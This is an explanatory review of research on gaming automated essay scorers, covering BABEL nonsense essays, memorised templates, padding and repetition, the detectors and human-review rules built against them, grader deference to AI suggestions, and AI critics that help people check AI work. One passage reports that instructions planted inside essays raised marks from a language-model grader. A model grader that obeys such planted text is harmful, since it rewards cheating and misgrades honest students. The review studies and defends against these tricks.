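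According to Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the team needed only four weekly meetings to build a program that got high scores from all four scorers they could access. Most of the published scores come from an ETS website where people could pay to practise for the GRE and have e-rater mark their essays. Perelman submitted BABEL essays there and received 38 scores, none of them below 4 out of 6. Sorting Perelman's list of scores by length gives this pattern:

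| Length of essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 899 words | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 900 words or more | 0 | 11 | 15 |

These essays were all equally meaningless, unlike students' essays, so the longer ones can't have earned their higher scores by saying more. Perelman made the longest ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

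Perelman also received comments from the website, including one that a top-scoring essay took a "clear and insightful position on the issue". The only essay the website rejected had 1,071 words, which was over the limit.

### A detector for BABEL

In an ETS study, *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from real tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none triggered a warning.

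The cause was the way e-rater adds up its features. Rarer vocabulary raises the score, however rare it gets. Every BABEL essay used rarer vocabulary than any of the students' essays, but the formula had no way to flag this as suspicious.

The same oddity made BABEL essays easy to catch. Cahill and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a set of decision trees that vote on each case, to recognise combinations of feature values that occur in BABEL essays but not in students' essays. They then tested it on essays that it had not seen in training:

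| Essays | Number | Flagged as BABEL |
|---|---|---|
| BABEL essays | 21,851 | all |
| Student essays with similar e-rater scores | 19,409 | none |
| Further student essays from high-stakes tests | 434,656 | 90 |

In the last group, the detector flagged about one essay in 4,800. (The 76 flags reported in the paper's abstract are from only one of the five writing tasks.) Human readers had already given 89 of the 90 flagged essays the lowest score or no score. A false alarm would do little harm in a high-stakes test, because a flag sends the essay to another human reader.

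Some of the 90 may not be false alarms. The one Cahill and colleagues print refers to the "perusing" section of the test and to worms without "characteristic predators". It looks as if somebody took an existing answer and replaced "reading" and "natural" with synonyms.

The repair worked almost perfectly at catching BABEL essays. Perelman replied that it "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to expose e-rater's proxies, and the detector leaves those in place. When Cahill and colleagues gave the BABEL essays to a newer version of e-rater, it marked many of them lower, but it still gave a 5 to almost all of those written for one task from a test of English. Perelman expects that a student who memorises rare words and pads sentences would benefit from the same weakness without triggering the detector.

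Cahill and colleagues describe some evidence against this. In a 2014 experiment, Bejar and others at ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, whereas BABEL essays consist almost entirely of such words.

Neither experiment covers the cases in between, such as a sensible essay in which a third of the sentences are pretentious padding. A coached student is more likely to write that than pure nonsense. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture would be harder to detect, but they doubt it would fool e-rater as effectively as BABEL did.

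### What a human reader prevents

ETS's best defence is that e-rater does not score GRE essays by itself. Under the rules Perelman quotes from ETS's website, at least one trained person scores every essay. If that score and e-rater's closely agree, the student gets the average. If they don't, a second person scores the essay, and the student gets the average of the two human scores.

If a student managed to submit a BABEL essay, e-rater might give it a 6, but a human reader would probably give it a 1. Because the two scores differ so much, a second reader would score the essay, e-rater's score would no longer count, and the final score would be about a 1. The scores from the practice website therefore show what e-rater scores highly, but not that nonsense could get a high GRE score.

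The rule is less effective when gaming raises e-rater's score only slightly. Suppose a student pads an essay that deserves a 3 until e-rater gives it a 4. If the human reader gives it a 3 and the rules count a one-point gap as close agreement, the student gets a 3.5, half a point more than the essay deserves, and nobody reviews it again.

One way to prevent this is to use the machine only to check the human score. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) discusses a "check score" model, which compares e-rater's score with the human one. If the final score comes from humans alone, a student gains nothing directly from a higher machine score. But somebody still has to read every essay, which gives up much of the saving that makes automated scoring attractive.

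### Are language models harder to fool?

A language model can process the meaning of an essay, so it should be less likely to give nonsense a high score. The best test of this here is *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), which studied a scorer for a *situational judgment test*. In this kind of test, students read about a problem, such as two friends arguing over a group project, and write how they would deal with it. The answers are like very short essays, averaging 54 words. The test measures skills such as collaboration, and writing quality is not supposed to count.

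The scorer first uses models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family to check the answer for relevant behaviour, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression with weights based on human ratings then converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers by 318 students, changed them in various ways and scored them again. The original answers had an average score of 3.11.

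| Change to the answer | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | −0.29 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | −0.02 |
| Add a summary of the scenario | +0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | +0.17 |
| Corrupt 30% of the characters at random | −0.13 |
| Rewrite at about a third-grade reading level | −0.22 |
| Rewrite at about a college reading level | +0.11 |
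| Swap in an answer to another question about the same skill | −0.73 |
| Swap in an answer to a question about a different skill | −1.42 |

Padding did not raise scores. Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer without raising the average score, and repetition, one of the most effective tricks in 2001, lowered it. The scorer tolerated a very large number of spelling errors, though a person can barely read text with 30% of its characters corrupted.

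The stock sentence raised scores slightly. It contains a little relevant content, so some increase may be fair, but a student could memorise it and add it to almost any answer. The spread of scores also shrank when Walsh and Ivan added it, which suggests weak answers gained more than strong ones. They tried only one such sentence, so several together might have a larger effect.

The results for off-topic answers are more worrying than they first appear, because the lowest possible score is 1. The original answers averaged 2.11 points above that minimum, while answers to the wrong question about the same skill averaged 1.38 points above it, about two-thirds as much. A student who memorised one good answer about collaboration might therefore do fairly well on any question about collaboration, and could also change a few details to fit the new question.

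These results may not apply to essay scorers in general. Walsh and Ivan tested one system, and its designers had excluded writing quality from the score. A scorer for an English exam has to reward vocabulary and grammar, so it can't become robust by ignoring them. The test was also mainly for low-stakes practice. The researchers used a fixed list of changes rather than searching for whatever would fool this scorer, as the writers did in 2001. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they recommend that other developers repeat the exercise on their own systems.

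Language models also have their own weakness. In a study of Estonian exams, Karjus and colleagues found that instructions placed inside an essay could raise the mark a model gave it.

Much of the evidence on fooling scorers comes from the companies that own them, partly because outsiders can't easily get access. Perelman says ETS would let him use e-rater only if it could review his publications and remove references to its product. He also says Pearson, another large testing company, refused him access to its scorer in 2012.

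### How often do real students game scorers?

Experiments show what can fool a scorer, but not how many students try. Surveys give some evidence of that. In *Effects of Pre-Examination Disclosure of Essay Prompts* (2005), Powers sent possible GRE questions to about 2,000 people about to take the test, and 199 later described how they had prepared. Only about eight of them (4%) said they had memorised essays.

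The true share could easily have been higher, since nine in ten people did not take part and those who had memorised essays had reason not to say so. ETS did not start using e-rater for GRE scores until 2008, so these students had no automated scorer to fool.

Students prepared stock material for human readers too. Perelman cites a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which paragraph after paragraph used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. The human readers noticed the pattern at once, but Perelman worries that a machine would reward it.

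GRE scores contain a possible sign of such gaming. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did, on average. They suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise long, well-written passages. Human readers would mark such passages down for being slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward their grammar and structure. But Perelman points out that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the", which might explain part of the gap without any gaming.

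The most direct evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English, a largely machine-scored test that people take to qualify for jobs, university places and residence in countries such as Australia. Hughes and Clesham (2024) report in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* that memorised answers are "by far the most prevalent" form of attempted gaming. Websites and coaching companies teach students templates, which are general essays with gaps for the topic. A typical template says that the topic is much debated nowadays, that there are persuasive arguments on both sides, and that the essay will reach a well-supported conclusion.

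Not every attempt to fool a scorer works. Hughes and Clesham found that coaches had told some students to speak like robots or imitate a British accent in the speaking test, because they believed the scorer gave higher marks for it. These students may gain nothing or even do worse, so the number who try to game a scorer can overstate the number who succeed.

In 2022, Pearson introduced software that detected templated answers and automatically gave them a zero. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe their detector for essays in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. It cuts known templates into pieces and looks for close matches in the essay, so that students can't avoid detection by mixing several templates. It also looks for text copied from the question, and counts the remaining words as the student's own. If 170 words of a 250-word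 essay match templates and 30 match the question, only 50 words, or 20%, count as the student's.

In a test on 106 essays, the detector caught 32 of the 55 (58%) that human raters had marked as heavily templated. It flagged none of the other 51, but with so few essays, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. That would be a serious problem if each false alarm gave an honest essay a zero. Pearson says it also checks samples of flagged essays by hand, and in 2024 it added human review.

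It is not always clear what counts as gaming. Two raters judged whether each of another 4,000 essays was templated, and they agreed only 77% of the time (a kappa of 0.45). Every student learns phrases such as "in conclusion", and some start from a template but then write a lot themselves.

After each new version of the detector, the share of essays it flagged jumped and then gradually fell. The share could have fallen because fewer students used templates, or because students switched to templates the detector was worse at catching. Suppose 10% of students use templates and the detector catches 58% of them, so it flags 5.8% of all essays. That figure drops to 2.9% if half of those students stop using templates. It drops by the same amount if they all keep using templates but switch to new ones, of which the detector catches only 29%.

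Samant and colleagues read recent essays and online forums, and concluded that many students had switched templates. Forum users warned that "the algorithm had changed" and offered new templates. Some of the advice improved, though, with more videos telling students that a template alone would not be enough, and that they had to address the question and write correct English around it. So the detector may have made some students prepare better.

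Pearson removed the percentages from the published graph, so readers can't tell how common template use is, only that it is common enough to support a coaching industry. A testing company could estimate the rate by having trained raters check a random sample of essays every few months. The raters would also catch templates missing from the detector's list, so the estimate would not fall just because students had found new ones.

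### Old tricks and new scorers

Scorers have improved unevenly at handling repetition. It fooled e-rater in 2001, and ETS added a filter for it. But Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi on a neural-network scorer, a much more modern design, in which duplicating an answer raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Repetition backfired only in Walsh and Ivan's own system.

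A newer design is therefore not automatically safer. According to Cahill and colleagues, Higgins and Heilman reached a similar conclusion in 2014 after trying simple tricks on three of the best open-source scorers for short answers. They found that vulnerability varied greatly and that they could not predict it from a scorer's design, so developers have to test each one.

Stock language has been harder to deal with than repetition or nonsense. It helped writers in 2001, it fills today's templates, and one polite sentence raised scores from a GPT-5-based system. A filter can't simply ban familiar phrases, because good essays also contain them and differ in having substance between them.

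The usual solution is to send doubtful essays to a human, but people also have trouble recognising templates. Samant and colleagues found that raters who see a template for the first time often assume the student wrote it. They recognise the template only after reading nearly the same words in several other essays, and by then they have scored the first one.

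## What happens when students and graders work with machine comments?

Testing companies rely on human readers to catch essays that fool an automated scorer. But readers who can see the machine's assessment may judge an essay differently from those who can't. In schools, some graders read an AI model's suggestions before commenting on a student's draft. This is the closest classroom match to a person overseeing an AI system with a critic's help.

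Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested the arrangement with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (TAs) in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. This is the course mentioned earlier, where AI-assisted comments led to better revisions but not to better results on a later test. The two results came from different judges.

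### Eleven teaching assistants and an AI critic

Students wrote two essays. In one, they analysed a policy, such as a tax on farms' water use. In the other, they found a news article about a market failure and proposed a solution. For each essay, they submitted a first draft, received a TA's comments and then submitted a final draft.

The rubrics had about 35 items per essay. One item, for example, required students to explain that consumers and producers both bear the burden of the tax. For each item, a tool called FeedbackWriter used GPT-4o to do three things:

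1. find the sentences in the essay that address the item
2. judge whether they satisfy it
3. draft a comment, which is praise if the item is satisfied and otherwise a question that hints at the gap without giving the answer away

If a student had discussed only how the tax affects consumers, the TA saw a suggested comment with a question about who bears the burden and advice to think about both sides of the market. Next to it was a stock comment from earlier semesters. The comment box started empty, and the TA could insert either comment, edit it, write something else or reverse GPT-4o's judgment.

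TAs in the comparison condition had the same screen, rubric and stock comments, but no AI suggestions. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned each TA and their whole class to one condition for the first essay, then switched them to the other for the second. A strict TA or a strong class therefore affected the results in both conditions.

| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first drafts | 47% | 50% |
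| Average score, final drafts | 69% | 67% |
| Average score on a later quiz | 59% | 56% |
| Comments per first draft, first essay | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, second essay | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of comments per essay | 286 | 157 |

Lu and colleagues found an advantage of five points, or about two rubric items, for the AI condition after adjusting for starting scores, assignment, and differences between students and between TAs. The raw averages for the final drafts differ by only two points. They understate the advantage because drafts in the AI condition started three points lower and more of them came from the first assignment, on which students scored lower.

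They report this as an effect size of 0.50 and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. That estimate is probably too high. Final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a difference of 5 points is an effect of about 0.3, which would move a student to about the 62nd percentile. An effect of 0.50 implies a standard deviation of only about 10 points, which may be the spread left after the statistical model accounts for the student, the TA and the first draft.

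The TAs took about as long with the suggestions as without them, but they wrote nearly twice as much. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more comments rather than better ones. To find out, researchers would need a group of TAs who wrote as many comments unaided, which would presumably take them much longer.

In a second field experiment, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied 11 TAs in a machine learning course who could choose whether to comment on each answer. After marking an answer, a TA was randomly assigned to see either an AI-written draft comment or no draft. The drafts raised the share of answers that received comments by 10.8 percentage points, and the TAs spent about 10 seconds longer on the feedback stage. In both courses, AI suggestions led TAs to give more feedback but did not help them finish sooner.

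### The critic also marked the revisions

The five-point advantage depends on marks from GPT-4o, which scored the drafts using the same procedure that had produced its suggestions to the TAs. Lu and colleagues did not use the TAs' own marks because the marks for first drafts were provisional and some TAs were much stricter than others, despite several meetings to agree on standards.

But a shared procedure can make revisions look better than they are. Suppose two students write that the water tax will make shoppers pay more and farmers earn less. Their answers satisfy the rubric item about the burden of the tax, but GPT-4o misses this because neither student uses the word "burden".

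- In the AI condition, the TA accepts GPT-4o's suggestion and asks the student who bears the burden. The student adds a sentence with the word in it, and GPT-4o now counts the item as satisfied.
- In the other condition, the TA sees that the explanation is fine and says nothing. The student leaves it alone, and GPT-4o counts the item as missing again.

Only the first student's score rises, although both students understood the point from the start. TAs said GPT-4o tended to be stricter than they were, so such mistakes were probably common.

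Lu and colleagues give several defences of their scorer. One is that, although language models are known to favour text they wrote themselves, the students wrote these essays and the suggestions contained no model answers. This answers the self-preference problem well, but it doesn't help with the example above, where the critic and the scorer misread the rubric in the same way.

An expert also marked 60 of the essays by hand, item by item, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgments. That is respectable, but it leaves an average of more than five disagreements per essay, and the advantage in question is only two items per essay. GPT-4o's errors would bias the comparison if it gave undeserved credit more often to students who received its own suggestions, but not if it made the same errors equally often in both conditions. We can't tell which happened from the overall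 agreement rate.

The expert's marks could do so if there were more of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need roughly 350 final drafts, marked by someone who didn't know which condition each came from. The expert took a little over 13 hours to mark 60 essays, so marking 350 would take about 76 hours, a modest amount of work for a trial of this size.

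A newer model would not be a substitute, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each agreed with the expert on about 86% of the judgments, hardly more than GPT-4o. A scorer from a different company might be more independent of the critic, but OpRaise found that models from three companies agreed with one another more than with human markers.

### Agreement or deference?

The TAs' final judgments matched GPT-4o's 88.7% of the time, but this figure combines real agreement with *deference*, or accepting a judgment without checking it properly. The TAs could see GPT-4o's judgment while they made their own, and they had to change it if they disagreed. A TA who left every judgment unchanged without reading the essays would have matched GPT-4o 100% of the time.

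When graders defer to an automated scorer, it can look more accurate than it is. Suppose GPT-4o misgrades 15 of every 100 items. A TA who checks every item and corrects every error will agree with it on 85. A TA who checks only half the items will find about 7 or 8 of the errors and agree with it on 92 or 93.

TAs may have let some errors through. On first drafts, they reversed an average of 4.7 judgments per essay in the first assignment but only 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which is plausible. Individual TAs can't have caused it by growing complacent as they got used to the tool, because different TAs used it for each assignment after the swap.

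But 0.7 out of 35 items is only 2%, while the expert disagreed with GPT-4o on 15.4% of items across equal numbers of essays from both assignments. If GPT-4o was wrong only 2% of the time in the second assignment, it must have been wrong about 29% of the time in the first, where TAs reversed only about 14% of its judgments. Whatever the split between assignments, the TAs left in place many judgments that the expert would have changed. Some of these may be differences of opinion about borderline items, since the TAs also disagreed with one another.

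In interviews, the TAs said that they made up their own minds before looking at GPT-4o's judgment, and that they would rather the critic be too strict than too lenient. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something". A false alarm at least makes the TA look at the passage again, while nothing on the screen prompts a second look when the critic wrongly approves an item.

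*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gives experimental evidence that graders defer to AI. Teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person. They could change the score. In the version that the news site Silicon Canals describes, the work had a score of five, although the ticks on the page added up to the correct total of eight.

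When teachers corrected scores that were too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if the score was labeled as AI-generated rather than human, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The work and the score were the same, so the label must have made the difference. But teachers also failed to fully correct the scores they attributed to people, so only part of the problem is specific to AI.

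We can't tell from the Greek result how much of the 88.7% is deference. The Michigan TAs saw highlighted sentences as well as a judgment, which may have made errors easier to find. They also had 35 judgments to check per essay, often for dozens of essays, whereas the Greek teachers had little to check and could add up the total themselves.

Teachers also often pass on AI-written comments without changing them. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, analysed 1,349 draft comments on short answers, mostly in chemistry or computer science. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts to students unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. The most active tenth edited about two-thirds or more of their drafts.

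These figures don't prove that anyone was careless. The drafts averaged only 43 words, and many may have needed no changes. The teacher had marked the answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote anything, so a person had made the most important judgment. Many teachers also saw only a few drafts, so "never edited" may sometimes mean that a teacher approved just two comments.

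When teachers did edit, they mostly shortened the comments, from an average of 48 words to 41, and often replaced an explanation with a simple correction. A busy student might find the shorter version easier to use, but would learn less about why the answer was wrong. An edit therefore doesn't always mean that human review has improved a comment.

A better way to measure deference is to vary the AI's advice at random and see whether graders' marks change with it. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, does this. Some teachers mark a student's answers alone, some with an ordinary chatbot, and others with an AI assistant set to be either fair or harsh. If teachers with the harsh assistant give lower marks than those with the fair one, the difference measures how much the assistant influences them.

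Lu and colleagues' trial also can't show how much the TAs' checking helped, because no students received GPT-4o's comments directly. The university's announcement is headlined *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them*, but the trial did not test the second half of that claim. The TAs reversed some of GPT-4o's judgments and edited some of its comments, which suggests that their work was useful, but it is unknown whether it affected the students' revisions.

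### Why didn't quiz scores improve?

The day after each final draft was due, students could take an extra-credit quiz on the same economic ideas. The people who marked it did not know which students had received AI-assisted comments. GPT-4o had no part in the marking, so the quiz scores do not have the same problem as the revision scores.

In the adjusted comparison, students in the AI condition scored 0.7 points lower, which is not significantly different from zero. Their raw average was higher, at 59% compared with 56%, but the second quiz made up only 49% of the quizzes in the AI condition and 59% in the comparison condition. Scores on the second quiz were about 35 points lower than on the first, so that imbalance alone would produce a gap of about three points.

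This comparison also has a flaw, because it holds the quality of the final draft constant. If AI-assisted comments teach students something by helping them write a better final draft, comparing only students with equally good final drafts misses that benefit. But in the same model, a final draft that was 100 points better went with a quiz score 9 points higher, so a five-point improvement would correspond to less than half a point on the quiz. Adding that back still leaves a total effect of about zero.

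Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice. A student who gets a comment about the burden of a tax revises that passage once and moves on, which may not be enough to learn the idea. The researchers also say that detecting a difference in learning would take a larger sample.

Lack of practice is a reasonable explanation, and a stronger one than sample size. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +0.7 points. If the quiz had covered all 35 ideas equally, and each student had remembered one of the two additional ideas in the revised essay, quiz scores would have been about three points higher, which the trial should have detected. But the quiz may have missed the ideas on which the AI condition gained most.

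Other explanations are also possible:

- Students may have fixed the passages that the comments pointed to without learning the economics behind them. This would be another case of better performance without transfer.
- The advantage in the revisions may partly be an artefact of using GPT-4o as both critic and scorer. Students who had only learned to satisfy GPT-4o would have nothing extra to show on the quiz.
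- Students chose whether to take the quiz. They took 77% of the possible quizzes in the AI condition and 85% in the other. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in participation, but if the students who stayed away were unusually strong or weak, the averages would be misleading.

Switching TAs between conditions may also have made the comparison less clear, since a TA who used the AI suggestions for the first essay might have written better comments alone for the second. But this would have reduced the difference in revisions as well as in quiz scores, so it doesn't explain why only the quiz showed no benefit.

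Blind human marking of the final drafts would rule out at least one of these explanations. If the five-point advantage disappeared, the original result mostly reflected GPT-4o's preferences. If it remained, students wrote better essays without doing better on the quiz. Researchers could then test the practice explanation by having students write several essays on the same ideas before the quiz.

### Judging the draft before seeing the comments

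Students can defer to AI comments too. A student who does whatever the comments recommend may improve a draft without practising noticing what is wrong with it.

Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, tested whether it helps to make students judge their own work first. The experiment covered 1,176 first-year students of biology, chemistry and physics at four universities. They wrote short scientific arguments, received feedback and revised, three times over six weeks. Ates randomly assigned 48 whole course sections to four kinds of feedback:

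- *peer feedback*: comments from two classmates
- *direct AI feedback*: comments from GPT-5, which described strengths and weaknesses but was not allowed to rewrite the text
- *reflective feedback*: the student assesses the draft against the rubric, and only then sees GPT-5's comments
- *hybrid feedback*: the student assesses the draft, gets comments from classmates and then from GPT-5, and writes a short memo explaining which suggestions to accept or reject

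In week 10, about two weeks after the last revision, the students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision and without AI. The table gives the effect sizes:

| Comparison | Improvement from draft to revision | New task without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI compared with peer | 0.25 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Reflective compared with direct AI | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Hybrid compared with direct AI | 0.40 | 0.48 |

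Direct AI feedback helped students improve their current draft more than classmates' comments did, but the advantage disappeared when they worked alone on a new task. Students who assessed their own work before getting AI feedback did better on both measures than those who got direct AI feedback. On the new task, which was marked from 4 to 16, the average was 12.6 with this reflective feedback and 11.5 with direct feedback. An experiment that measured only the revised drafts would not have shown that direct AI feedback's advantage over peer feedback was temporary.

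Students in the peer condition also judged writing, because they reviewed their classmates' drafts. Only the students who received direct AI feedback didn't have to assess anyone's work, and they had the lowest average on the new task. This fits the idea that judging drafts teaches people to write better ones, although the gap between direct AI and peer feedback could be due to chance.

Ates acknowledges the main problem, which is that the students who assessed their own drafts also did more work. They may have learned more because they spent longer thinking about the assignment, and the order of the steps may not have mattered. Students in the three AI conditions were also taught how to use the tool, but this affects only comparisons with the peer condition.

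The amount of work doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Students given hybrid feedback had to do much more than those given reflective feedback, since they also reviewed classmates' drafts and wrote a memo. Yet their advantage was only 0.11 for revisions and 0.09 on the new task, and neither difference was significant.

A simple experiment could separate the effect of effort from the effect of order. Every student would complete the same self-assessment and receive the same AI comments, but half would do it before seeing the comments and half afterwards. If the students who assessed their drafts first still wrote better on a new task, the benefit would have to come from the order.

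Ates also examined why self-assessment helped. Students who did it used the feedback more and did more to plan and monitor their revisions. Statistically, these differences accounted for a little over 40% of the advantage on the new task. But this doesn't prove that the differences caused the advantage, because more motivated students might both use comments more and write better later.

The benefit may be greatest for students who are bad at using feedback. Students who scored low on an initial questionnaire about using feedback were the most disadvantaged by direct AI feedback, though Ates treats this finding as exploratory. If it holds up, a tool that shows its comments immediately is least suitable for the students who may need the most help.

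The same precaution is possible for graders. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, TAs saw the AI's draft only after they had marked the answer, so it couldn't influence the mark. FeedbackWriter relied on the TAs to form their own opinions first. A tool could enforce this by hiding the AI's judgment on each item until the TA has entered their own. That would probably take longer, but TAs deferring to the AI couldn't inflate the measured agreement between them.

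### Comments that students ignore

Many students ignore AI comments. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analysed 655 writing tasks that teachers set for 14,236 students in grades 1 to 12. About half of the students did not change a single character of their text after receiving AI feedback. The share was similar across age groups, types of task and characteristics of the feedback. In earlier research, between 20% and 71% of students who got feedback made no revisions.

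The records show what students did but not why. Some may have been satisfied with their text, run out of time or had a teacher who didn't ask for a revision. A student who read the comments and remembered them for the next essay would also count as having ignored them.

Even so, when many students don't revise their essays, the average gain understates how much the comments help those who do. Suppose comments raise the mark of every student who revises by 10 points, but half the class doesn't revise. The class average then rises by only 5 points. A developer could try to increase that gain by improving the comments or by getting more students to use the existing ones. The second approach has more potential here, because doubling the average gain through better comments alone would require a gain of 20 points for each student who revises.

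Studying only the students who revised would not be a fair test of the feedback, because they are probably more motivated than the others. A fair test has to compare everyone who was offered feedback, including those who never used it, with everyone who wasn't.

Students can also try to use a comment and fail. *Nonengagement and unsuccessful engagement with feedback in lower secondary education* (Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein, 2025) distinguishes students who don't revise from students who revise without success. The student who wrote that computers give people entertainment might be asked in a comment how entertainment benefits society. That student could skip the comment, or could add that "entertainment is good for society because it is entertaining". Neither response would improve the argument, but a student who skips the comment needs a reason to revise, while one who adds that sentence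 needs help with reasoning.

Better comments don't guarantee better revisions. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 graduate students wrote an argumentative essay and revised it after feedback from a teacher, from AI given a plain request, or from AI told to reason step by step. The step-by-step feedback scored higher than the other two kinds on a rubric for argument quality, but the essays improved by similar amounts in all three groups.

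With about 23 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.8, so it can't show that the three kinds of feedback work equally well.

The quality of the AI feedback also depended on the quality of the student's first draft, but the quality of the teacher's feedback did not. If weaker drafts received weaker AI comments, the students with the most to learn got the least help. This needs checking because there were so few students.

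Students may also reject AI comments for good reasons. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who didn't know where their comments came from rejected more than 40% of the AI's and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. If the rejected comments were wrong or irrelevant, the students were right to reject them. Rating a tool by how many of its comments students accept would then give it a higher score when students fail to notice bad comments.

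Students' trust in a comment can also depend on who they think wrote it. Borchers and colleagues cite research by Nazaretsky and others in which students considered feedback less credible when they knew it came from AI. In the Michigan trial, students knew that their TAs had an AI tool but not which comments it had suggested. They may have taken GPT-4o's comments more seriously because they appeared under a TA's name.

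In *Writing With Machines and Peers*, Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025) followed ten graduate students who received both AI and peer feedback on a long paper. The students mostly used the AI's comments to meet the rubric and make surface-level edits, and their classmates' comments to develop their ideas. Ten volunteers in a course on educational technology aren't typical students, but their choices suggest that the overall share of comments students use may not show which parts of their writing change.

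Students' opinions of feedback are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In *Teacher peer or AI*, an experiment by Weidlich and colleagues (2025), students found a teacher's feedback less fair and harder to accept than feedback from classmates or a language model, and they said they were less willing to revise in response to it. But the teacher's feedback improved their scientific arguments the most, and the language model's improved them the least overall.

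## Do AI-written critiques help people judge AI work?

A person overseeing an AI system, unlike a teacher grading an essay, may need help to check its work. Since 2022, researchers have been testing whether AI critics can provide that help, and the early results were encouraging.

### Eight critiques of a summary

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's first experiment in full. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

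Hired raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from OpenAI's model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries were written by the same model, by people trying to write a good summary, or by people who deliberately hid a flaw.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
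| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Raters' criticisms of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The hidden flaws are the best evidence, because whoever wrote the summary could check whether a rater had found the right one. The lower ratings are harder to interpret, because nobody knew what the correct rating was. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and a rater who has just read eight complaints might lower the rating even if the complaints are petty.

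The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

OpenAI acknowledged that summaries aren't hard to judge, since a person can judge one in about ten minutes. The critiques therefore helped people notice things they could have found themselves with more care. Critiques written by people were still more helpful than the model's.

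Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to write a critique identifying the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A judge therefore shouldn't treat a lack of criticism as a sign that the work is sound.

### Planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on computer code, which is harder to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in code that ChatGPT wrote.

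To train a critic, developers need to know which critiques are right, and ordinary code doesn't come with a list of its bugs. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to plant some:

1. A contractor edits working code so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug, as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one.
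4. Contractors compare several critiques of the altered code. They rate whether each one caught the planted bug, whether it invented problems, and how helpful it was overall.

One function was supposed to create several separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to create several references to the same list, so a change made through one reference would appear in all of them. A critic that flagged only the function's name would have missed the bug.

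OpenAI used the ratings to train a reward model and then trained CriticGPT with that model. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time for planted ones. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library that the code used.

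The natural bugs probably favoured the human reviewers, because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught. The planted bugs were harder, but they differed from the mistakes that ChatGPT usually makes. Neither set shows how well CriticGPT would catch the natural bugs that people overlook, which matter most for oversight.

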